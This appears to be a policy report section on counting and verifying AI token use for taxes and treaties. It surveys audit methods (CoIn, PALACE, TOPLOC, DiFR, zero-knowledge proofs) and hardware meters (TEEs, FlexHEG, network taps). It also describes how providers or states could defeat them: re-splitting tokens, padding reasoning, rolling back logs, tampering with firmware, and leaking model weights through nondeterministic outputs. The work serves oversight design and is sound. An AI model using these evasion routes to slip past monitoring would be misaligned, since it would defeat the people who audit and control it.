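According to PRIA's summary, the tax applies to the tokens' fair market value, so a company would gain little by making its tokens larger or smaller. A company that processes a trillion tokens worth $20 per million owes 2% of $20 million, or $400,000. If it makes its tokens twice as large, it processes half as many, each worth twice as much, and still owes $400,000.

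The revenue measure is more useful when a company stops selling tokens. If the company instead charges $2 for each customer complaint that its model resolves, there is no token price to look up, but 3% of its revenue is still easy to calculate.

The rule relies on the token measure for free use, but the tokens may have no single market price. If a company sells the same tokens for $20 per million to customers in a hurry and $10 to those who can wait, a trillion free tokens could owe $400,000 or $200,000. Bundles are a problem for both measures. A company that adds AI to a $30 office subscription could attribute $3 of the price to AI and argue that the tokens are worth no more than that. If a company uses a model only internally, there is neither revenue nor a market price. An authority could estimate a value from similar models, but the strongest internal models may have no close equivalent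 on sale.

Revenue is the better starting point for a tax, and token counts could extend the tax to use that nobody pays for. Revenue is nearly useless for monitoring a treaty, because a dangerous project may earn nothing. A treaty inspector would do better to measure computation, with electricity readings and evidence about individual computing jobs as support.

| Unit | Can outsiders measure it? | Can the seller redefine it? | Does it follow economic value? | Does it follow risk? |
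|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Visible text yes, hidden reasoning with difficulty | Yes, with a new tokenizer | Roughly, within one model | Weakly, since small and large models count alike |
| Bytes | Yes, once the law fixes a format | Yes, by compressing the output | Poorly, since video outweighs text | No |
| FLOPs | Mostly by estimate | Partly, by changing number formats | Less and less as models become more efficient | Better than the other units, but not for harmful uses that need little computation |
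| Energy | Yes for a building, less easily for AI alone | No, though the choice of what to include matters | Less and less as chips and models improve | Roughly, for large sites |
| Revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Partly, through bundles and internal transfers | Fairly well for paid use, not for free or internal use | No |

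## Whether a reported token count can be checked

Whichever unit a law adopts, the provider usually does the counting, and it can gain by getting the number wrong.

### Why a provider might misreport

Irwin and colleagues assume the company is dishonest. Such a company reports too many tokens to its customers and too few to the tax office. Suppose it bills the customer for 4,000 output tokens on the seven-cent request, instead of the true 3,300, and declares 2,500 to the tax office. At $20 per million tokens and a 10% tax, it overcharges the customer by 1.4 cents and underpays its tax by 0.16 cents.

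A provider takes a risk if it reports fewer tokens to the tax office than it bills to customers, because an inspector can ask a customer for the invoice. If it gives both the same low count, it loses money, since each dollar of tokens it hides saves 10 cents in tax but loses a dollar in revenue. Under-reporting therefore pays mainly where nobody's bill depends on the count, as with free chatbots, flat monthly subscriptions and a company's own internal use. A tax on revenue also misses these uses, so they are where a tax office would most need a token count, but it would have the least information there to check the count against.

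### One text, several counts

The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, so the text alone doesn't establish how many tokens a model generated. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that names Damascus as the world's oldest city. The model generates two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the word can also be spelled with four valid tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". A provider that reports four tokens doubles the charge, and the customer can't tell. The provider could also advertise half an honest rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens, taking the rival's customers while earning the same per answer.

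One defence is to make the provider publish the probability that the model gave to each token. An odd split of the text into tokens then stands out, because the model would hardly ever have generated it. Many providers also restrict the model to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to a set share, so it could not have generated a token outside that group. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the split with the most tokens that still passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as texts get longer.

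But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that looks for a somewhat longer split and reports it only if it passes the test. They tried it on answers to 600 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the program could add up to 11.2% to the token count when p was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. The extra revenue was greater than the cost of running the program. These results come from small models, and the trick worked only when the randomness of their choices was set high, as is common in creative writing. With a strict p, the possible overcharge is too small to matter much.

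Irwin and colleagues list re-splitting among the ways a company could under-report tokens to a tax office. It probably helps less with under-reporting than with over-reporting. Tokenizers tend to use long tokens and models are trained on text split that way, so a model's output is usually close to the shortest split already.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose removing the incentive by charging per character. They prove that if the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices, and the provider must gain nothing by splitting the text differently, then the price can depend only on the characters. Single characters are themselves tokens, so any text can be split into its characters, and every other split must cost the same as that one.

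To convert a per-token price to a per-character price, the provider divides it by the average number of characters per token. At four characters per token, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs $0.00004 however it is split into tokens. Under the per-token price, it cost $0.00004 as two tokens and $0.00008 as four.

If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In the researchers' tests, a provider with an average margin of 20% made a profit on 92.4% of the small Llama model's answers. It lost money on answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English, so this scheme shares the language problem of tokens and bytes. Charging by the character also doesn't stop a model from being wordy.

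A tax law could define the taxable count for visible text as the number of tokens a published tokenizer produces from it, without changing anyone's prices. The tax office could then run that tokenizer itself. The official count would sometimes differ slightly from the number of tokens the model generated, but everyone would get the same result. Neither this rule nor a price per character helps check the count for hidden reasoning, which made up 3,000 of the 3,300 output tokens in the seven-cent request.

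### Auditing reasoning that customers cannot see

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. It cites a single run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens on a set of puzzles and cost $66,772.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate such a bill. A provider can report too many tokens, or it can pad the reasoning with text of little use. A correct meter would count padding that the model really generated, and a tax office would have no reason to object, although a customer would.

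CoIn is an attempt to catch both without making the provider reveal the model's reasoning. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then hashes the embeddings into a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it, and sends the auditor the top hash, which commits the provider to the whole set. When a customer complains, the auditor picks some tokens at random and asks for their embeddings and the hashes that connect them to the top. If these reproduce the top hash, those tokens were in the tree from the start.

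That only shows that the provider committed to something, so CoIn also checks whether the text makes sense. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the text looks wrong, the auditor draws more blocks. If every block fails, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer may ask to see the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on medical, coding, mathematical and general questions. It caught up to 94.7% of inflated bills when there were three invented tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged about 10% of the tokens. CoIn can also wrongly flag honest providers. Its two networks rejected 12% and 17% of genuine material, partly because some real reasoning has little bearing on the final answer. Sampling more blocks should prevent many of these errors, but a provider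 that is wrongly flagged still has to reveal the text it wanted to protect. The audit also needs the provider's cooperation throughout.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, presents PALACE, a model trained to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the question and answer alone. PALACE first sorts questions by subject, because a proof and a medical query need different amounts of reasoning. The researchers report low relative error on mathematical, coding, medical and general questions.

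PALACE has an advantage over CoIn for a tax office because its estimates can show that a count is too low as easily as that it is too high, whereas CoIn looks for tokens that should not be there. PALACE is in effect a more precise version of the norm rates that Irwin and colleagues propose, with a separate norm for each question instead of one for each type of model, so it would be fairer to a provider whose customers ask short questions. But a model can reason briefly or at length about the same question, so PALACE's estimates are better evidence of the total for a thousand requests than of the count for a single request.

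Irwin and colleagues want researchers to develop this kind of estimate further and to study watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider builds into a model's choice of words. They ask whether a watermark could guarantee a token count and survive a provider's attempts to defeat it, which nobody has yet shown.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three recent auditing methods and concluded that audits that rely on the audited party's own evidence can miss large misstatements. An authority therefore needs evidence that the provider does not control, or a way to check the provider's records against something the provider cannot alter.

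### Running the request again

The most direct test is to run a recorded request again on a machine the verifier trusts, which is called recomputation. The version below combines Cankaya's procedure with the one in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

1. The provider keeps a full record of each request, including the hidden reasoning and the settings, and soon sends the verifier a commitment to it.
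2. The verifier picks some of the commitments at random, and the provider submits the matching records.
3. The trusted machine feeds the whole text, prompt and output together, through the same model. At each position it works out which token the model would have chosen next.
4. The verifier compares these choices with the recorded tokens. If they agree closely enough, the verifier accepts the record, and the token count is just the length of the list.

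The verifier already has the output, so it can process all of it at once, the way a model processes a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as generating the output.

Recomputation can detect most of the false counts described so far. If the provider claims that the model wrote "Da" and "ma", the trusted machine will produce "Dam" instead. Reasoning that the provider invented will not match the model's recomputed output. Deleted reasoning should also be detectable, because each token depends on all the text before it, and the model would often produce different tokens if part of that text were missing.

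Checking a token count by rerunning the inference requires someone other than the provider to handle the model and the customer's text. Cankaya proposes doing this in a sealed environment where each side has its own trusted machine and no result leaves until the two machines agree. If the provider can't produce a record that matches its commitment, it fails the test outright. If the record matches but the rerun gives a different output, Cankaya calls for an investigation, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault.

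Technical faults can cause mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that made Anthropic's models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks. A recomputation during those weeks would have shown mismatches even though no one intended to deceive.

### Why two honest machines disagree

Even without a bug, a rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

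AI chips do billions of such sums, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the chip is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. In an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model set to always pick the most likely token gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times.

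Developers can write software that always adds numbers in the same order. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab removed much of the variation this way on fixed hardware, and a verifier could then check whether the two outputs are identical. A treaty could require such software, but companies use many kinds of chips and programs, so a general method has to tolerate small differences without accepting false records.

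In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a partial record of the model's internal state. After every 32 tokens, it saves the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. Large numbers are useful because rounding affects them less. The verifier recomputes the numbers and compares their exponents, which give each number's rough size. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart on average.

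In the tests, TOPLOC correctly identified every record as honest or false. No honest run had more than 28 mismatches, even across different chips and software. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using the wrong model produced at least 125. TOPLOC adds only 0.26 milliseconds of work per token. A provider that generated a trillion tokens a day would need about eight terabytes to store each day's fingerprints.

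TOPLOC has an important weakness for counting tokens, though, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a provider that generates the text with a cheaper model and then runs it through the advertised one.

DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. When a model picks a token, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always gives the same sequence. If the provider agrees on the seed in advance, the verifier can reproduce them and compute, for each position:

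difference = (score + noise of the verifier's choice) − (score + noise of the recorded token)

The noise is scaled by the randomness setting. If both machines choose the same token, the difference is zero. A difference of 0.01 suggests rounding, while a difference of 5 suggests that something else produced the token. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens before deciding.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each of nine setups per model. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines. They then tested for cheating, with false alarms limited to 1%. With 300 tokens, DiFR could detect almost perfectly when a provider had stored the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 to save money. Subtler cost-cutting took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.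 DiFR sometimes missed the smallest changes in the largest model when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip, but it detected them when the verifier used the same hardware as the provider.

| | TOPLOC | DiFR (token version) |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must supply | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the text | The tokens and the seed |
| Extra work for the provider | 0.26 ms per token | None |
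| False alarms | None in the tests | Set at 1% |
| Shows that the model wrote the text | No | Yes |

Anyone can already use DiFR to spot-check a company that serves an open-weight model, and Karvonen and colleagues did so with several providers of Llama 3.1 8B. For closed models such as Claude or Gemini, the verifier would need access to the model. For any model with hidden reasoning, the verifier would also need the reasoning. Recomputation would then be close to the white-box audit that Irwin and colleagues want to keep as a last resort, although doing it at a sealed site would make it easier for companies to accept.

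### Proving a count without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider would not have to hand over the model. Such a proof shows a verifier mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the provider would prove that a specific model, which it had committed to earlier, produced a particular output from a particular input. The provider does all the work of making the proof, and the verifier needs neither the model nor a machine able to run it.

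*NanoZK* (2026) shows how such a system can work. A language model is a stack of layers, each taking a list of numbers from the layer below and passing a new list up. The provider runs the model as usual and hashes the list at each boundary. It then makes a separate proof for each layer, showing that the layer turns one hashed list into the next. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that the chain begins with the input and ends with the output. Because the proofs are separate, many machines can work on them at once. Each proof is at most about 7 kilobytes.

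The difficulty is the time it takes to make the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proving as the bottleneck and says that verification takes little computation. In a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

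Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM would need about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check it. Karvonen and colleagues repeat these figures but describe the 18 days as proving time, which fits better with the 2.4-second check. Both calculations are based on a separate proof for every token. A provider could instead prove a single pass over the finished text, similar to the pass the verifier runs in recomputation.

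Newer results suggest how long a proof might take. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving facts about training that takes 131 seconds to cover a 512-token text on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the 5,800 tokens of the seven-cent request would take about 25 minutes. The actual time would probably be much longer, because the largest part of the work grows with the square of the text's length. Leading models are also far larger than this one, although the proving time grew only about eightfold when the model became 104 times as large.

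Ansari estimates that zero-knowledge proofs for leading models cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable. None of the four providers in the comparison offers them, and Ansari's rating implies roughly five to ten more years of research. This is a strong argument against attaching a proof to every answer, but a weaker one against proving a random sample, since 300 requests at 25 minutes each would take one machine about five days. For this reason, Cankaya keeps the proofs as a second plan, to replace the sealed environment if they become practical.

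*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* introduces a method that needs less computation but gives up some of the certainty. The provider commits to all the numbers that pass through the model, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and later reveals those along a few paths that the verifier chooses. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. The method relies on an observed tendency for different models to produce clearly different numbers, not on mathematical proof, and each check reveals a small part of the model.

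### How many records to check

Few authorities could afford to rerun every request, but they don't need to. Suppose that a fraction f of a provider's records is false and that the verifier picks n of them at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − f, so all n picks miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time.

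| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

Finding a 1% rate takes 300 checks whether the provider has logged a million records or a trillion. Rerunning 300 requests the size of the seven-cent one would take about four minutes on one H100 chip, assuming the same 70-billion-parameter model and 50% utilisation as in the compute accounting example.

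A tax office can also spread its checks over time. With 50 checks a month, it has a 39% chance of catching a 1% rate in any one month and a 99.8% chance over a year. A treaty inspector has less time, and the last row of the table shows the problem for one looking for a few dangerous requests among millions of harmless ones.

The formula assumes that the provider commits to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check, and that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only a fraction d of the false records they examine, f × d replaces f in the formula. CoIn detected mild inflation 40.1% of the time. At that success rate, if 1% of records were false, 300 checks would have only a 70% chance of detecting at least one, and the verifier would need 746 checks to get back to 95%.

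False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of honest records fail the test, then by the same formula an honest provider has a 95% chance of at least one alarm in 300 checks. It would set off three alarms on average, while a provider that falsified 1% of its records would set off about six. An honest provider would set off six or more in roughly one audit out of twelve, so the number of alarms alone can't support an accusation. The verifier would have to retest each suspicious record, using more of the same customer's output or hardware that matches the provider's.

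Counting false records can also mislead when some records are much larger than others. Suppose a provider handles 999,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each and 1,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each. The agent tasks are 0.1% of the records but half of the tokens. If the provider declares each of them as 1,000 tokens, it hides almost half its use, and a verifier who checks 300 records at random has only a 26% chance of finding a false one. Giving large entries a higher chance of selection, as financial auditors often do, would not help because the false entries look small. The verifier would need a separate measure of each job's size, such as the chip time it took.

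### Requests that nobody recorded

Sampling a provider's records cannot detect requests that were never logged. If a provider handles a million requests and logs only 900,000 of them, all accurately, every check succeeds even though a tenth of the requests are missing. Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit, because they show only that a given record is true.

An authority can check whether a provider has left out paying customers' requests by comparing the provider's records with requests it knows were made. It could open ordinary accounts, send 300 test requests and then ask the provider for the matching records. If the provider omits 1% of its customers' requests at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will be missing. The authority could also compare the records with customers' own receipts. A provider's internal use has no outside customers,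 so the authority would have to account for the machines' chip-hours or record the traffic that passes in and out of them.

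## Whether the logging device itself can be trusted

An authority that wants to catch unlogged requests needs equipment that records them even if the provider objects. But the provider usually owns the building where this equipment runs, supplies its electricity and employs the people who can open the server cabinets. The device has to count correctly even though the provider controls its surroundings and may profit from breaking it. The provider also worries that a device with access to every request could leak customers' text or the model.

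Engineers have proposed four main designs. The meter could run inside the AI chip's protected area, or on a second processor sealed in a box with the chip. It could sit on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. The fourth design needs no special hardware, because the authority would time how quickly an ordinary chip solves test problems.

### Who might attack the meter

How strong the device must be depends on who attacks it. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms describes three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly attack the software, for instance by changing the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level program) or by disguising one kind of work as another. A well-funded group in a country with lax enforcement might also tamper with individual devices. A state can take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, or have someone plant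 a flaw during design or manufacture so that every device has the same hidden weakness.

Altering chips in a laboratory is slow and expensive, which limits how much computation an attacker can hide this way. To hide 5% of the work of 100,000 chips, a state would have to alter about 5,000 devices. If tampering leaves marks, inspectors who examine 60 devices at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. So for many purposes, a device only needs to show that someone has opened it. These inspections would not catch a flaw from the factory, because all the devices would look alike and none would show signs of tampering.

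### A counter inside the AI chip

Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment (TEE) that works with a second TEE on the server's main processor (CPU), made by Intel or AMD. The software that splits prompts into tokens and sends back answers usually runs on the CPU. The token counter would run there too, while the H100's TEE protected the model's calculations. The counter would have access to the text, including the hidden reasoning, so it could count all 5,800 tokens of the seven-cent request without relying on the provider's figures.

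A signed report would come about like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia builds a secret key into the AI chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, and does not run firmware without one.
3. The CPU computes a hash of the software it loads into its TEE, including the meter.
4. The AI chip signs a statement about its own firmware and settings. The software in the CPU's TEE checks the statement, and the two processors then encrypt the data they send each other.
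5. The authority sends a fresh random number. The CPU signs a statement containing that number, the hash of the software and a public key that the meter has just created. Because of the random number, the provider cannot send an old statement again.
6. The authority compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If they match, it accepts records that carry the meter's signature.
7. The meter counts the tokens of each request and adds the record to its hash chain. At the end of the reporting period, it signs the totals and the latest hash.

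According to Ansari, the H100 already has the built-in key, the firmware check and the chip's signed statement. Somebody would still have to write the meter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on something similar for training. In EQTY's version, keys in the CPU and the AI chip sign a record of the software that the server loads at the start, and a temporary key signs any data or code it loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can then check how a company trained its model.

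The statement in step 5 describes the software only as it was at startup. If a bug lets the provider change the meter's behaviour later, the hash will still match. The log will probably be stored on the provider's own disks, so the provider could switch the server off, restore last week's copy of the log and carry on from there. The authority would notice only if it had already received a hash covering the lost records, which is another reason for frequent reports.

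A TEE also does not stop the provider from running other software, as Petrie and Aarne point out. A provider could run the approved meter during the day and restart the same servers without it at night. To detect this, the authority would have to compare the metered work with the hours the chips were active, as in compute accounting.

The authority must also trust the companies that make the chips. Nvidia holds the key used to approve its chips' firmware, and outsiders can't read most of that firmware. A tax office in California might accept this, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't, given its suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip.

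Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken the protection of current trusted execution environments (TEEs). In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. TEEs mainly protect a customer's data from other customers and from the cloud company's software, but a meter has to be secure against a company that owns the machine and can tamper with it for as long as it likes.

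Petrie and colleagues also reported that Nvidia's system did not yet support work spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would. The 70-billion-parameter model from the compute accounting example needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a meter limited to one chip could not have covered even that model, let alone a leading one.

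The large providers do not offer this protection through the ordinary interfaces to their models, according to Ansari's September 2026 survey, which relies on documentation collected that May. Google rented out virtual machines that run inside TEEs, and AWS offered isolated areas on its CPUs, but neither had connected them to the service through which customers use its models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such protection for inference. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

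The hardware is already in the chips, so most of the cost would be software development. Encrypting the traffic between the two processors would also add some delay.

An authority that wanted to count operations instead of tokens could start with the H100's existing counters, which are there for debugging and record operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a dishonest owner. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress such counters.

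Ansari describes a more radical design by James Petrie that would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit would use up an allowance as the chip works and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough.

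### A sealed box with its own processor

Petrie and colleagues' design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a secure processor called the guarantee processor. This processor can be much simpler than an AI chip and doesn't have to be fast, so its makers could publish the whole design for anyone to inspect.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for the logging device. It should see what the chip is working on, keep accurate time and, if an agreement calls for it, be able to stop the chip. Outsiders should be able to check that it has no back doors. It should fit ordinary server racks and cooling systems, barely slow the chip and rarely raise false alarms. They roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable normally, 5% if a regulation required the device and 20% with high-level support. They wanted the system ready for large-scale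 use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies were planning.

Which data the device can monitor depends on where it is installed. For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne would route all data entering or leaving the AI chip through it. A quicker option is to build it into the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre owners can already replace this card with another manufacturer's, so a third party could build the device without redesigning the AI chip. But the network card doesn't carry data that chips in the same server or rack send each other over direct links. The card can read the AI chip's memory, but a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

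The device would encrypt the data that leaves the box, so that nobody could read or alter it on the way to another box. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic to the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's. Encrypting the direct links between chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory about 11%.

#### Counting operations across many chips

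The FlexHEG reports describe a meter that counts operations. Because many chips work on the same job, a simple running total would count some of the work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip passed on only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the correct total is 3,000.

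Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each device to keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed. A's list is "A: 2,000", and B's is "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". When a device receives a list, it adds any chips missing from its own and keeps the higher number for any chip on both lists. A ends up with "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", a total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data these chips normally exchange. When a result leaves the cluster, the device signs a certificate that includes the list.

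An authority that knew which model was running could convert operations into tokens. At 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, a certificate for 1.4 × 10^15 operations corresponds to about 10,000 tokens of the 70-billion-parameter model. Counting reasoning tokens directly would be harder. Petrie and Aarne list the length of a model's chain of thought among the more advanced properties that the device might one day check. Checking it would first require an accurate record of each calculation.

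To check that this record is true, the device could repeat a small part of the chip's work and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the device to be as fast as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would let it recheck about 0.5% of the calculations.

#### What happens when someone opens the box

The simpler version of the enclosure only has to show whether someone has tampered with it. Owners could add seals and cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do, and Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing methods within one to three years.

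The more ambitious version of the device responds to tampering. Sensors measure the electrical properties of a fine mesh of conductors in its walls, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the readings change and the device erases its secret keys, including the one that signs its reports. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by applying too much voltage to it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

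When a meter detects tampering, erasing its signing key should be enough, because the authority would notice that the signed reports had stopped. Destroying the chip makes sense only if an agreement has to prevent the chip from being used again. A tax office would find it hard to defend a device that destroys an expensive chip when a sensor fails.

Sealed hardware will also sometimes need repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's experience. At that rate, a box with a single chip would have a failure about every six years, while a sealed rack of 72 chips would have one about every 29 days. The owner could install spare chips from the start and leave broken ones in place, or an inspector could attend each repair. A small box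 would seldom need repair, but engineers would have to fit it closely around a particular chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

#### Trust, prototypes and cost

FlexHEG's designers want to avoid having to trust any one company or government. They suggest publishing the design and scanning randomly chosen chips to check that the factory followed it. A box could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result if one processor's output differed. Updates could require signatures from several parties, such as four out of six governments, so that no government could add functions to the meter on its own.

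Parts of the design exist. By April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail, and IBM and Private Machines sold small sealed security modules with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken these models, although someone had broken an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably get into even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A year later, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attacks.

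Petrie and Aarne expected a full development project to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for its separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work, not counting the work of combining them into a product. If the device were easy to add to existing servers, deployment could follow within two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it into new chips, those chips would take about four to eight years to displace the old ones in leading AI development. Large-scale use by 2027 therefore looks unachievable. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say that early ones "may need to compromise on security".

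### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A meter can be placed away from the chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting network taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. They call this equipment a Secure Gateway Device. It is meant to verify treaties between rivals, neither of which would accept a processor from the other.

The best place for it is just behind the gateway where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, because the device can then record the text in readable form. (If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic as well, the device records the encrypted version and the provider keeps the keys.) Each packet of data goes through several stages:

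1. The device overwrites the parts of the packet that a sender can normally choose freely, such as certain starting numbers, because a cheat could hide messages in them.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send signals by varying the timing.
3. A second processor computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets.
4. The device sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.

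The numbers that replace the sender's choices have to be random for ordinary network security. If either side picked them alone, it could use them to send messages, so the provider and the verifier pick them together. Suppose the provider commits to the binary number 1011 and the verifier to 0110. They then reveal their numbers and compare them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number.

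The two sides check each other's equipment with optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre between two cables. The provider gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The verifier can check that the provider's equipment has not altered the hashes. Both sides still have to trust the physics of the splitters, and the verifier must also be sure that the building has no other outside connection, such as a hidden radio or a signal on the power line.

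Hashes can sometimes reveal the text they were computed from. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time. If the device hashed each token separately and the data packaged with it was predictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up each logged hash to find its token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about a hundred packets together, so that there are too many possibilities to search.

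#### What a tap can count

The tap produces hashes that let someone count tokens later by recomputing the requests behind a random sample. Unlike the provider's own records, the hashes cover every request from outside, including any the provider leaves out of its log.

Hidden reasoning normally stays inside the data centre. For the seven-cent request, the tap would capture the prompt and the 300-token answer but not the 3,000 reasoning tokens. If the verifier picked that request, the provider would have to supply those tokens, because the model would not reproduce the answer without them. Work is harder to detect when its results never leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues want to combine the tap with checks on how busy the chips are, and perhaps with more taps on the cables between them.

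Some ways of smuggling information out would remain. Machines running the same model correctly don't always produce identical output, so a provider could make small changes to the model's answers without failing recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives the same result on the same hardware would remove most of this hidden capacity.

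Faked hardware failures could also carry information, but only about 1,000 bits a day for the whole cluster, so sending out one 300-token answer would take more than a week. These leaks matter for a treaty that bans secret training, but much less for a tax, since a provider can't run a business by smuggling out answers this way.

#### A simulation, not yet a device

As of April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had tested the idea only in a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-chip data centre in their example would send out about 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The simulation ran as ordinary software, so the gap is less alarming than it sounds. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and financial regulators already rely on taps that record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect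 a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time.

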